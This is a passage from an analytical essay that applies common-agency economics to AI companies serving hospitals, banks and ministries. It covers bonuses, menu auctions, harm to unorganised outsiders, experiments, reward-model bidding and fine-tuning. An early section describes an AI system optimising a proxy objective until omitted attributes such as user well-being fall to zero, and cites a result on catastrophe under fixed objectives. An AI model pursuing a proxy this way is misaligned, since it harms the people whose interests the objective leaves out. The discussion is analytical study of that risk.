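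Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer asks the system to maximise revenue and engagement. The four attributes count equally toward the total, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16. As it shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and someone who stopped watching then would judge the objective a success. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, which lowers the total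 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value (Theorem 1). They also gave conditions under which any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off (Theorem 2). Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

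The system in this model has no reason of its own to look after diversity, and it has no aversion to further effort, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker stops when another hour is no longer worth the bonus. Among the cases above, it most resembles the risk-neutral company, whose effort on the unpaid attribute drops to zero. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, object that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, left it unclear whether the bad outcomes are easy to avoid. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed objective based on outcomes almost always ends in catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results, so weak optimisation protects what the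 objective omits, much as weak bonuses protect the unpaid task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to have the system leave every omitted attribute as it found it, which they admit is hard when the set is large and unknown. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. Revision works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

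Both remedies assume a principal who cares about everything that might go wrong. The hospital and the bank would each revise their measures when their own results disappointed them, but neither would add a measure for the ministry's claimants. So with several principals, an attribute can go unrewarded even after everyone has noticed it. However, several customers may together reward more attributes than any one designer would think to list.

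### Rivals that correct each other, and audits that depend on success

This second possibility underlies an argument for having several principals. In 2005, Costa, Ferreira and Moreira used a model like Dixit's to study principals with biased preferences. By Carrasco's account, they found that two principals may do better than one if the biases are large, because competition offsets what each would do alone.

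In the linear model, suppose two tasks do not compete and each is worth 1 per unit to an organisation, with risk aversion and noise variances again equal to 1. A manager who values both tasks correctly achieves half of the first-best surplus. One who values the first at 1.5 and the second at 0.5 achieves 37.5%. If a second manager with the opposite bias is added and each sets bonuses separately, the pair achieves 44%, whatever the size of the bias. This is better than a single manager whose valuations are off by more than a third. The improvement depends on the biases being opposite, so if every customer of an AI company prefers speed to accuracy, adding more such customers does not correct the bias.

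Sinclair-Desgagné proposes a way to strengthen incentives without drawing effort away from the harder task. One principal always monitors its task and pays by results. The other examines its own task only when results on the first pass an agreed level, and then pays according to both. It sets the terms so that the agent expects to gain from the examination but loses money if the second task turns out badly. In the running example, the hospital would pay for signed letters as usual, and the bank would check the company's answers to its customers only after a good year for letters. More effort on letters makes the bank's examination more likely, and the company gains from an examination only if it has also worked on the bank's enquiries. Effort on each task therefore raises the company's financial return from effort on the other, even though the two tasks compete for its engineers.

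The principals must agree in advance on which task to watch constantly, and the bank must see the hospital's results, which hospitals may be unwilling to share. The agent's aversion to risk must also fall quickly as it grows richer. Sinclair-Desgagné's version of this condition is that the agent's prudence, a measure of how strongly uncertainty about the future makes it want to save, must be more than three times its risk aversion. The company in the opening example, which values an income of w at √w, has a ratio of exactly three and so just fails the condition. The ratio in the linear model above is one. A scattered group such as the claimants could not use the scheme in any case, because someone has to commission and pay for the examination.

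## Theory: bargains that suit every paying party and harm outsiders

Customers cannot watch a developer's engineers, but they can see much of what the finished model does, such as whether it searches the web or keeps a record of past conversations. When principals can observe the agent's choice, they can pay for the choice itself, and the free-riding that weakens payment by results may disappear. Bernheim and Whinston modelled this case in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), the same year they modelled hidden action.

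In a menu auction, each bidder offers a decision-maker a payment for each action it could take. The decision-maker adds up the offers for each action, subtracts its own cost of taking that action, and picks the one with the highest net payoff. Each bidder then pays what it offered for that action. Each bidder knows how much the others value each action. Bernheim and Whinston had in mind government construction contracts, where a firm may bid on several parts of a project, as well as waiters, secretaries who work for several professors, and officials who take bribes.

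Suppose the bank and the ministry both want the AI company to add a feature that assembles a profile of any named person from public sources. The bank would use it to trace debtors, and the ministry to check benefit claims. The feature is worth $6,000 a month to the bank and $5,000 to the ministry, and it costs the company $2,000. If the bank offers $1,200 and the ministry $800, the company is just willing to add it. Unlike with a bonus for hidden effort, neither customer can save money by offering less, because the total would no longer cover the cost and both would lose the feature.

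### Truthful offers

A principal's offers are truthful if they differ between actions by exactly what those actions are worth to it, except that no offer falls below zero. Write gᵢ(s) for the value of action s to principal i, and nᵢ for the gain that the principal keeps for itself. Its truthful offer for s is gᵢ(s) − nᵢ, or zero if that is negative. If all the offers are positive and the action costs the agent d(s), the agent is left with

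Σgᵢ(s) − d(s) − Σnᵢ.

Because the last term is the same for every action, the action that pays the agent best also maximises the joint surplus of the principals and the agent. Bernheim and Whinston proved that this holds even when some offers are zero, and that a truthful equilibrium always exists.

They gave two reasons to expect truthful offers. A principal always has a truthful offer among its best replies to the others' offers, so it loses nothing by being truthful. Truthful equilibria are also coalition-proof, which means that if a group of principals agreed on different offers that benefited all of them, some smaller group within it would abandon the agreement. Other equilibria are coalition-proof only if they give the principals the same payoffs as a truthful one.

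These results assume that an extra dollar matters equally to a party whether it is rich or poor. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) dropped this assumption in *Common Agency and Coordination* and found that truthful offers still lead to an efficient outcome, meaning that no other action and set of payments could make one party better off without making another worse off. But the agent's action may now depend on how the money is divided.

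Principals do not necessarily gain much from an efficient bargain. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the agent earns more when its principals disagree more. If the bank and the ministry both want the same block of computing capacity, worth $10,000 to either, they bid against each other until the company collects the full $10,000. Dixit and colleagues found the same when two or more lobbies compete for direct transfers from a government. If one lobby stops paying, the government gives that lobby's transfer to another, which pays the government back every extra dollar. Each lobby would be better off if none lobbied, but any one of them would then gain by starting.

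### Who counts in the joint surplus

The profile feature raises the joint surplus of the bank, the ministry and the company by $9,000 a month. Suppose it also costs 1,000 other people $20 a month each, in nuisance calls and time spent correcting false records. Together they lose $20,000 a month, which is $11,000 more than the three parties gain. But these people offer the company nothing, so in a truthful equilibrium it still adds the feature. Dixit and colleagues warn that their general efficiency result covers only the active players, and that people in the background may still fare badly. Consumers can be in this position too, since competing firms that share a sales agent may reach a collusive outcome without any agreement.

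Outsiders then depend on the agent's own concern for them. In *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994), interest groups offer campaign contributions in return for trade protection, and politicians care about both contributions and voters' welfare. Let *a* be the value the agent places on a dollar of general welfare relative to a dollar of payment. Under truthful offers, the agent maximises the organised groups' gains plus *a* times everyone's gains. Each dollar gained or lost therefore has a weight of 1 + *a* for an organised group and *a* for anyone else.

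The profile feature lowers general welfare, including the company's own costs, by $11,000. A company with concern a will add it only if it is paid at least $2,000 plus $11,000 times a. The bank and the ministry will pay up to $11,000 between them, so the company adds the feature unless a exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. Even a company that valued a stranger's dollar at 80 cents would add it. Governments may care far more about general welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in an empirical paper also called *Protection for Sale*, estimated that American trade policy in 1983 gave welfare 50 to 88 times the weight of contributions. But voters can remove a government, and they can't remove a company.

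Dixit and colleagues suggest that a government may care about general welfare for ethical reasons, to win re-election or to prevent riots. A developer might have similar motives, such as its staff's conscience, its reputation or fear of new laws. A concern for reputation protects people only from harm that becomes public. If a rival whose a is lower can build the profile feature, the bank and the ministry will buy from the rival, so the first company's refusal will not reduce the harm to the 1,000 people.

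Dixit and colleagues show that if the agent gives some weight to everyone's welfare, its choice is Pareto-efficient for the whole society, meaning that no feasible change would help someone without hurting anyone else. A Pareto-efficient choice can still cause a net loss. Removing the profile feature would hurt the bank, so keeping it counts as Pareto-efficient despite the net loss of $11,000.

### Organised and scattered interests

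If the 1,000 people could bargain as one, they would pay the company to leave the feature out. A company with no concern for others (a = 0) would accept $9,000 a month, the most that the bank and the ministry could offer above the feature's cost. Each person would pay $9 to prevent a loss of $20. The company would then make $9,000 a month, whereas adding the feature only covered its costs.

But suppose taking part in a campaign costs each person $50 a month, mostly in time. Nobody will spend $50 to save $20, even if her participation alone would decide the outcome. If taking part cost only $5, the group would gain from a campaign, but each person would still prefer to leave it to the other 999. They are too scattered to fund a campaign, like the benefit claimants who could not fund an accuracy check.

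The outcome also depends on the share of the population that organised groups represent. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, one component of the formula for trade protection reflects that share and the policymaker's concern for general welfare. If organised groups represent everyone, all gains and losses have the same weight of 1 + a, and lobbying no longer favours one group over another.

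Dixit and colleagues do not explain which groups organise. They suggest only that some people have personal connections to politicians and that some groups overcome free-riding. Lefebvre and Martimort consider the missing explanation a serious gap in a theory of politics. They say Mitra (1999) was the first to add a fixed cost of entering politics, so that a group becomes active only if it has enough at stake.

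Among those affected by a widely used AI model, large business customers most resemble the organised groups. Each has a contract worth negotiating over and staff who can ask for particular features at renewal. Governments can have a further advantage. Bernheim and Whinston show that a principal has more influence if its rewards cost it little compared with what they are worth to the agent. If a government can spend $1,000 of officials' time on a permit worth $3,000 to the company, its interests count three times as heavily as the bank's. The government could use this power to protect outsiders, and a fine of $10,000 a month would be enough to stop the profile feature, but its own ministry wants the feature.

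Individual subscribers influence the company mainly by cancelling, and the company loses only the fees of those who leave. Suppose a change to the model costs each of 1,000 subscribers $20 a month, but only 50 of them cancel their $20 subscriptions. The company loses $1,000 in revenue, while its subscribers lose up to $20,000. People who do not use the model have no subscription to cancel, and someone whose profile the bank orders may never learn which company supplied it. Trade unions, patient groups and consumer associations can reduce this imbalance because they are already organised.

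### When the paying parties fail to agree

Menu auctions also have equilibria in which the paying parties themselves do badly. In an example from Bernheim and Whinston, a seller can divide an object into two parts. Bidder A values the first part at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8. Bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. The best division gives each bidder its favourite part, for a total value of 12. But suppose each bids 7 for the whole object and nothing for the parts. Neither can gain by bidding for a part alone, because it would have to beat the other's bid of 7 and no part is worth more than 6 to either of them. A gets the whole object, so the total value is only 8. The seller receives 7, compared with 3 in the truthful equilibrium, so it has no reason to suggest the better division.

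Principals who want the same thing can also fail to get it. In *Games Played through Agents*, Prat and Rustichini (2001) give the example of two principals who each gain 2 from an action that costs the agent 3. Neither will pay 3 alone to gain 2, so both may offer nothing, although together they would gain 1 if they shared the payment.

The company's concern for outsiders could put the bank and the ministry in this position. If a is 0.5, the company wants $7,500 a month for the profile feature, which is more than the feature is worth to either customer alone. If a lies between 4/11 (about 0.36) and 9/11, the customers may end up either buying the feature or offering nothing. If they offered nothing, their failure to coordinate would save outsiders $20,000, but a single conversation between them might end it.

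Lefebvre and Martimort report doubts about the case for truthful offers. A principal could instead pay for one particular action and nothing for any other, and such offers support many inefficient equilibria. They also cite a 2009 result by Chiesa and Denicolò that when each principal cares about only part of what the agent does, all the principals may be better off in an equilibrium without truthful offers.

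Private information causes problems even without such coordination failures. In Martimort and Stole's *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information* (2015), the agent knows its costs but the principals do not. Each principal offers less than its full value for an extra unit, because a generous offer would also overpay an agent with low costs. This is a form of free-riding, since each principal ignores the loss to the others when the agent supplies less.

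Suppose three customers each gain $4 from an extra unit of some quality, such as accuracy in a rarely used language. The company's cost per unit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range above some minimum. Under Martimort and Stole's formula, each customer offers $4 for the extra unit minus the difference between the company's actual cost and the minimum, or nothing if that difference is more than $4. The table shows the offers when the difference is $2.

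| Value of an extra unit to each customer | Total value | Total offer |
|---|---|---|
| One customer at $12 | $12 | $10 |
| Three at $4 | $12 | $6 |
| Six at $2 | $12 | $0 |
| One at $10 and two at $1 | $12 | $8 |

As the same total value is divided among more customers, the amount supplied falls towards zero. An unequal division can do better than an equal one, so a large business customer has more influence than several small ones with the same combined stake.

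The customers may also be unsure of one another's valuations. In Martimort and Moreira (2010), *Common agency and public good provision under asymmetric information*, the agent learns about each of two principals from that principal's offer. The agent could tell the bank that the ministry had offered little, to try to get more from the bank. Each principal guards against this by offering less for an extra unit than the unit is worth to it. In every equilibrium in which the offers reveal the principals' valuations, the agent supplies less than the three parties would choose if they all knew those valuations.

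Lefebvre and Martimort found that hidden effort also brings back free-riding if payments cannot fall below zero. They also raise a more basic objection to menu auctions. If principals can write the agent's action into a contract, society could also write a rule requiring the action that is best for everyone, including groups that never organised. In the example, if the bank can pay for the profile feature, a legislature can ban it. The theory therefore needs to explain why no such rule exists. Perhaps the legislature is slow, or the bank and the ministry have influence there too. When effort is hidden, a legislature cannot easily require it either.

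### Offers that nobody accepts

In a menu auction, the winning bidder's payment depends on the losing bids. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies the role of unused offers in a different setting, where each principal deals with the agent over a separate outcome, as when two firms sell to the same customer. Earlier work had shown that principals can use simple menus to reach any equilibrium outcome that more elaborate contracts could produce, but it did not establish which menus they would offer.

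Feng's method treats the rivals' menus as part of the agent's preferences, which turns each principal's problem into a familiar one with a single principal. The solutions are compatible only if an agent who is indifferent between several options can make a choice that suits every principal. If the agent is never indifferent, the method finds every equilibrium except those that rely on menu items no agent picks. Feng calls such items "strategic shields", because they deter a rival from changing its own menu. Someone who examined only an AI company's signed contracts might therefore misjudge whose offers had influenced them. The method works best when principals care only about their own outcomes, so it does not directly test whether bargains over a shared feature are efficient.

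### Several developers

With several agents as well as several principals, an efficient equilibrium may not exist. In one of Prat and Rustichini's games, one principal gains if two agents both agree to a change, and the other gains if either refuses. Suppose the gains are 10 and 6, so the change is efficient. The opponent can offer up to 6 to whichever agent is cheaper to win over. To secure the change against any such offer, the supporter would have to pay each agent 6, and the total of 12 exceeds its gain of 10. No fixed set of offers is stable, so the principals vary their offers at random and the change sometimes fails. In this game, an efficient equilibrium exists only if the opponent's gain is at most half the supporter's.

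The same problem arises when two principals try to buy a committee's votes. The supporter of the more valuable alternative would pay a bare majority of the members. That supporter could then replace one of them, almost for free, with a member who had been offered nothing, so the arrangement is unstable. Prat and Rustichini conclude that the better alternative is never certain to win, however much more valuable it is.

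Outsiders who try to pay competing developers to hold back are in the supporter's position. Suppose a consumer association does organise the 1,000 people and can spend up to the $20,000 they would lose, while the bank and the ministry bid together for the profile feature. The bank and the ministry need only one willing supplier, so the association has to pay every company that could build the feature to refuse. If there is one such company and it has no concern for others, the association can keep the feature off the market for $9,000 a month. With two such companies it must pay $18,000, and with three it would need $27,000. That is more than the whole loss, so with three companies no equilibrium keeps the feature off the market for certain.

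## Experiments with people and language models as common agents

When customers make truthful offers, the AI company they share chooses whatever is best for all the paying parties together. The best-known experiment on whether people bid this way counted against the theory. It appears in Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, and again in the published article, *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001). Kirchsteiger and Prat noticed that common agency games also have what they call natural equilibria, in which each principal offers money for at most one action.

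Suppose the company can set a shared model to answer quickly, carefully or somewhere in between, all at the same cost. These invented values are in thousands of dollars a month.

| Setting | Worth to the bank | Worth to the hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Careful | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the truthful equilibrium, the company chooses the middle setting, for which the bank pays 2 and the hospital pays 4. In a natural equilibrium, the bank offers 8 for the fast setting, the hospital offers 8 for the careful setting, and neither offers anything for the other settings. The company accepts the bank's offer. Neither customer can restore the middle setting alone, because it would have to match the other's offer of 8 for a setting worth only 6 to it. Each customer is 2 worse off than in the truthful equilibrium, while the company earns 8 instead of 6.

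Kirchsteiger and Prat had people play a game in which the natural and truthful equilibria predict different actions. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's action in 65% of matches and the truthful equilibrium's action in less than 5%. Their explanation is that natural bidding takes far less calculation. If a model has ten features that can each be on or off, a truthful bidder may have to price 1,024 versions of it, whereas a natural bidder prices one. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (Boultzis, 2019) lists ease of calculation among the reasons economists favour truthful equilibria, but the calculation is easier for an economist who knows everyone's values than for a bidder who has to guess them.

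The 5% figure comes from a game that Kirchsteiger and Prat chose because the two kinds of bidding lead to different outcomes in it. If one customer's favourite setting is also the best for everyone who pays, natural bidding can reach it. But if the best setting is a compromise that is nobody's first choice, natural bidding may miss it.

### Paying for what the agent would do anyway

*Horizontal and Vertical Conflict* (Galiani, Long and colleagues, 2016) tested a different prediction, that an agent earns more when its principals disagree more. Ninety students at Xiamen University in China played 16 paid rounds in groups of two principals and one agent. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round.

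The agent chose a tax rate t of 25%, 50% or 75% to pay for a public good. A player with income y kept (1 − t)y and got 2√(2t) from the public good. Principals could promise the agent a payment for each rate. The agent's income was always 2, and the principals' incomes varied. A richer principal prefers a lower tax, so the two principals were in conflict when their incomes differed, but a rate of 50% is always best for the three players together.

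| Principals' incomes | Payment predicted by Galiani and colleagues | Prediction with only three tax rates | Average payment | Average tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 48% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 0 and 4 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 48% |

Agents earned more from more divided principals, although only the step from the second row to the third was statistically significant. Galiani and colleagues describe the effect as smaller than predicted. Part of the gap arises because the agent can choose any tax rate in their formula. For incomes of 0 and 4, under the formula, the agent would set a tax of 200% without the richer principal's money, and the richer principal pays to prevent this. With the three rates available to the students, truthful offers add up to 0.73, close to what the principals paid.

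The first row is harder to reconcile with the theory. Principals with equal incomes want the same tax rate as the agent, so they have no reason to pay anything, yet together they paid 0.56 points a round. A point was worth 10 US cents, so the mistake cost them little. Galiani and colleagues suspect that some students found the game too complicated. The 57% who answered every question correctly on a quiz beforehand responded about twice as strongly to inequality as the whole group. A bank would make the same mistake, with more money at stake, if it paid an AI company extra for a feature the company already planned to build.

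The average tax rates look efficient, but a mix of groups choosing 25% and 75% can also average 50%, and the agents' earnings suggest that many groups chose those rates. Before payments, an agent earns 3 at a rate of 50%, 2.91 at 25% and 2.95 at 75%. In the most unequal groups, agents averaged 3.72, or 2.94 without the 0.78 they received in payments, so most of them must have picked 25% or 75%. With equal incomes, agents averaged 2.97 before payments, which implies that fewer picked those rates. So agents seem to have compromised less here too when the principals disagreed. Truthful offers don't reliably lead to compromise, because they leave the agent indifferent between all three rates, and a small error by either principal can tip the choice.

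### Favours and reports

People can also do better than the models predict. The dissertation *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* includes a contracting game with either one or two principals. A single principal generally wrote contracts that guarded against agents who pretended to care about fairness and then defected. Two principals found the game harder and earned less, but they recovered part of the loss by returning each other's favours. The free-riding models described earlier have only one round, so their principals have no chance to do this. A hospital and a bank that renew their contracts every year could take turns paying for an audit, provided each can see that the other has done its share.

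Alevy (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Common Agency*, questioned the theory's main prediction for regulators, that having several principals weakens an agent's incentives. He derived an equilibrium in which incentives stay strong and set up an experiment to test the two predictions against each other.

When there are several agents, principals can also use them as informants. Han and Leal (2024) describe contracts in which payments depend on the agents' reports of whether a principal has departed from its expected offer. The agents in the experiment could gain by agreeing on a false report, but they usually told the truth. As the game went on, they became better at coordinating on both true and false reports. If AI developers were the agents, their customers would need to worry more about collusion in a long relationship than in a short one.

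### Reward models that bid on words

*Games played through agents in the laboratory* (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2020) tested Prat and Rustichini's theory with human principals and computerised agents. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used no human players. Its agent is a language model, and its principals are reward models, each trained to score text for one quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

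A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate. In CAGE, a method by Chen and colleagues, each reward model acts as a principal and scores the 50 most likely candidates on one quality. The user gives each quality a weight, and a candidate's value to a principal is its score multiplied by the weight of that principal's quality. For each candidate, the principal can then offer the language model any amount between zero and that value.

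The language model responds by choosing new probabilities π that maximise

π·Y − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where Y lists the total offer for each candidate and π₀ contains the base model's own probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets how costly it is to move. The solution is to multiply each base probability by exp(Y/τ) and rescale so that they sum to 1. With τ = 0.1, as in the main experiments, an offer of 0.1 for one of two equally likely words raises its probability from 50% to 73%.

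Each principal's gain is the average, over all candidates, of its value minus its offer. A program repeatedly computes every principal's best reply to the others until the offers stop changing. The first-order conditions imply truthful offers. The program makes 50 calculated offers per principal at every token, a kind of bidding that Kirchsteiger and Prat's players seldom managed.

These principals still free-ride, as interest groups do in Lefebvre and Martimort's model when they can pay only for success. Suppose two words are equally likely at first, and one is worth a total of 1 to the principals while the other is worth nothing. If the principals share the value equally and τ = 0.1, the offers settle as follows.

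| Principals | Total offer | Probability of the valued word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |

With five principals, the valued word is no likelier than it was in the base model.

Chen and colleagues state a general version of this effect in their Theorem 3. With J principals, the equilibrium probabilities maximise

π·Q − Jτ KL(π‖π₀) − J c(π).

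Here Q is the user's weighted score for each candidate, and c is τ times the logarithm of the largest factor by which any candidate's probability has shrunk. Both penalties for moving away from the base model grow in proportion to the number of principals, much like the cost of risk in the formula for one task.

Only the second J seems to follow from the rules of the game. For two principals in the example, Theorem 3 gives the valued word a probability of 74.5%, but either principal would then gain by offering more, and the offers settle at 77%. Replacing Jτ KL with τ KL gives the right answer. The change also fits the economics better, since the language model in this game is risk-neutral and free-riding arises only because offers cannot fall below zero. Principals who want to make one word rarer have to pay for all the others, and the second penalty reflects that expense. Under either version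 of the formula, the model stays closer to its base when there are more principals.

### Did the bidding improve the answers?

Chen and colleagues compared CAGE with methods that combine reward models or specially trained models without bidding. They used two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of score combinations that a method can match or beat as the user's weights vary. Mean inner product is the average score after weighting each quality as the user asked. The table compares CAGE with the best of the other methods on each task. The hypervolumes in the last row are on a different scale from those above.

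| Base model and qualities | Best other method | Hypervolume, other and CAGE | Mean inner product, other and CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, helpful and harmless | MOD | 114.05 and 261.26 | 0.513 and 0.795 |
| Alpaca-65B, helpful and harmless | GenARM | 262.23 and 356.32 | 0.722 and 0.828 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, helpful, harmless and humorous | GenARM | 7.17 and 7.26 | 0.684 and 0.723 |

On the first task, hypervolume rose by 129% and mean inner product by 55%. Chen and colleagues claim improvements of more than 200% and 150%, apparently because they mistook the ratio of the two scores for the percentage increase. With three qualities, the gains are small and uneven across the 31 sets of weights. CAGE did best when users traded helpfulness against humour and did worse than GenARM when they traded harmlessness against humour. Chen and colleagues suggest the base model was already harmless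 enough for the bidding to add little.

It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from the bidding. With τ = 0.1, CAGE multiplies the offers by ten before adding them to the base model's log-probabilities. GenARM, as tested, multiplies its reward models' outputs only by the user's weights. CAGE may therefore do better partly because it gives the reward models more weight relative to the base model. In a separate check, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4, which halves the multiplier, reduced CAGE's hypervolume from 271 to 219, though mean inner product hardly changed. Comparing CAGE with a version of GenARM that uses the same multiplier would separate the effect of the bidding from that of the multiplier.

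In the safety tests, the language models also always wrote the most likely candidate word. An offer that raised a word's probability from 10% to 30% did not change the output if another word was still more likely, so the tests provide little evidence about the finer shifts in probability that the theory describes. The bidding is also slow, taking 67 seconds per prompt compared with 22 for GenARM.

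### Reward models are not customers

The hospital, the bank and the ministry in the opening example have separate budgets and aims, whereas in CAGE one user sets all the weights and can change them if the answer is unsatisfactory. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness bid against each other, but both do so for the same user. A test in which several users give one assistant conflicting instructions would come closer to common agency, because no single user could resolve the conflict by changing the weights.

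The offers are also just amounts that the program subtracts from a score, not money that anyone pays, so they cannot show how much a bank would spend on accuracy or when it would switch to another supplier. The program also has access to every principal's values, whereas customers have reason to hide theirs. People in the laboratory returned favours and paid 0.56 for nothing, but principals that only compute best replies can do neither.

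The tests keep the base model fixed, so they leave out the developer's hidden effort. CAGE is better evidence about how to combine several scores in a running model than about whether a market would pay for the right scores.

### A quality without a bidder

CAGE shows in a running model that only the penalty for moving away from the base model protects an unrewarded attribute. No principal bids for an attribute if no reward model scores it or the user gives it a weight of zero.

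In one example, a conversation about music classes for babies, Chen and colleagues put all the weight on humour. CAGE and GenARM both scored close to 1.0 for humour. Harmlessness had no weight, but a reward model later scored it at −1.24 for CAGE and −2.17 for GenARM, where higher is better. So the two methods served the only active principal about equally well but differed on a quality that nobody had bid for. This is a single prompt, and the difference cannot come from free-riding because only one principal was active.

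When several principals do bid, their free-riding should strengthen the protection, because it keeps the model close to its base. Similarly, in the multitask example, customers who cancelled out one another's bonuses left more effort for the task nobody paid for. But staying close to the base model also preserves its faults. If the base model often misstates the rules on benefits, and the ministry's reward models score only speed and politeness, claimants will get faster, more polite answers with much the same errors.

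## Fine-tuning as a partial move from shared to exclusive agency

A customer that dislikes the faults of a shared model can try to get its own. An exclusive agent serves only one principal, so other principals' payments don't draw it away from that principal's work, but that principal must pay its full cost. Manufacturers face a similar choice with shops, which may stock several brands or agree to stock only one.

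*Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) models two manufacturers that compete for a place in one shop. Each names the profit it wants if the shop stocks only its brand and if the shop stocks both. The shop then chooses and keeps what is left. Suppose the joint profit of the shop and the manufacturers would be 10 with brand A alone and 8 with brand B alone. If it would be 11 with both brands, the shop stocks both in the equilibrium that the manufacturers prefer, and they keep 3 and 1, which is what each brand adds to the total. If it would be only 9 with both, the shop deals exclusively with A, which keeps 2 and leaves the shop 8. In both cases, the parties reach the arrangement with the largest joint profit.

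Selling two brands should never earn less than selling one, since a shop that has both could stop selling one of them. Bernheim and Whinston conclude that manufacturers need exclusive contracts only when their separate payments interfere with each other. This happens in a version of their model where the shop dislikes risk and sets prices that the manufacturers cannot verify. In that version, exclusivity always results if the brands are identical, but the shop carries both if demand for one does not depend on the price of the other. The payments do not interfere when the shop is risk-neutral, so a risk-neutral AI company would give its customers less reason to seek exclusivity.

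The hospital and the bank in the two-task example have such a reason. When the two customers acted separately, the total surplus was 33% or 34% of the first-best level, compared with 40% under a joint contract. If the company served only the hospital, the hospital would pay a rate of 0.50, and the surplus would be 37.5% of the first-best level. Customers who cannot cooperate would therefore end up with exclusivity. But the bank could buy the same arrangement, so the two would bid against each other until the company kept the whole gain.

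### Who the joint profit leaves out

The joint profit covers only the two manufacturers and the shop they are bargaining with, not consumers or other shops. Bernheim and Whinston show how exclusivity can harm a second shop in a market that opens later. Suppose each market yields a profit of 10 with brand A alone, 8 with brand B alone and 12 with both, and B must invest 3 before it can produce. B would add only 2 to profits in the second market, so it will not invest unless it also sells in the first. If the first shop excludes B, A faces no competition in the second market. The two manufacturers and the first shop gain 5 from the exclusion, while the second shop loses 6.

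A ban on exclusive contracts may not help. A could instead persuade the first shop to buy so much of its brand that there is no room left for B, which can be even more wasteful. In the hidden-action version with identical brands, a ban lowers prices for consumers but leaves the shop worse off.

All these results assume that the brands are substitutes, that no manufacturer already has a contract, and that the parties can pay each other fixed sums. The last assumption fits large AI contracts better than small ones, for which developers usually charge by use. More importantly, an AI company can copy its model and train the copy for the hospital without changing the bank's version, whereas a shop that drops a brand stops selling it.

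### The price of a private model

Suppose a base model costs 100 and 50 customers share it, so each pays 2. A private model would be worth 10 more to one of them, but that customer would have to pay the full 100, or 98 more than now. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model for one customer or purpose, costs 1 and gives that customer 8 of the extra 10 in value.

| Arrangement | Extra value | Extra cost | Net gain |
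|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Private model | 10 | 98 | −88 |

If fine-tuning always captures four fifths of the extra value, a private model is better only when that value exceeds 485. Few customers will have that much at stake, so most who want something different will fine-tune a shared model and still split its main cost with others.

Customers can also spend too much on customisation. If all 50 want the same improvement, each will pay 1 to fine-tune its own copy, for a total of 50, even if the developer could build the improvement into the base model for 20. No customer would pay the 20 alone, because the improvement is worth only 8 to it and fine-tuning its own copy costs 1.

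The cost of 1 may recur. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private version of someone else's software that its owner must adapt whenever the original changes. If the gain of 8 arrives evenly over four years and the developer replaces the base model twice a year, retraining uses up the entire gain.

### Levels of customisation

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to customise a model. Another is retrieval, in which software searches the customer's documents and adds relevant passages to each request. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training), subject to a licence.

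| Level | What the customer controls | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Task, tone and permitted topics | The model and the developer's higher-ranking rules |
| Retrieval | Which documents the model can consult | How well the model uses them |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | Examples or scores for the further training | The base model and its retirement date |
| Open weights | Further training, where the model runs and how long it stays in use | What the model learned in its original training |
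| Private training | Data and objective from the start | Suppliers of computing power |

The cheaper levels are sometimes inadequate. In *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), Lorica describes the software company C3 AI, whose in-house programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, a model passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. Leading models with additional tools passed about 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond.

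From fine-tuning onwards, a customer can help set the score used to train the model, which is otherwise the developer's job. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, which entered public preview in November 2026, lets a business customise an open-weight model by rewarding it for resolving customers' problems, following company policy, and answering quickly and cheaply. The business no longer has to pay a developer and hope its engineers respond. But the business chooses the measures, so a quality it does not value still goes unrewarded.

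### What customers can buy in 2026

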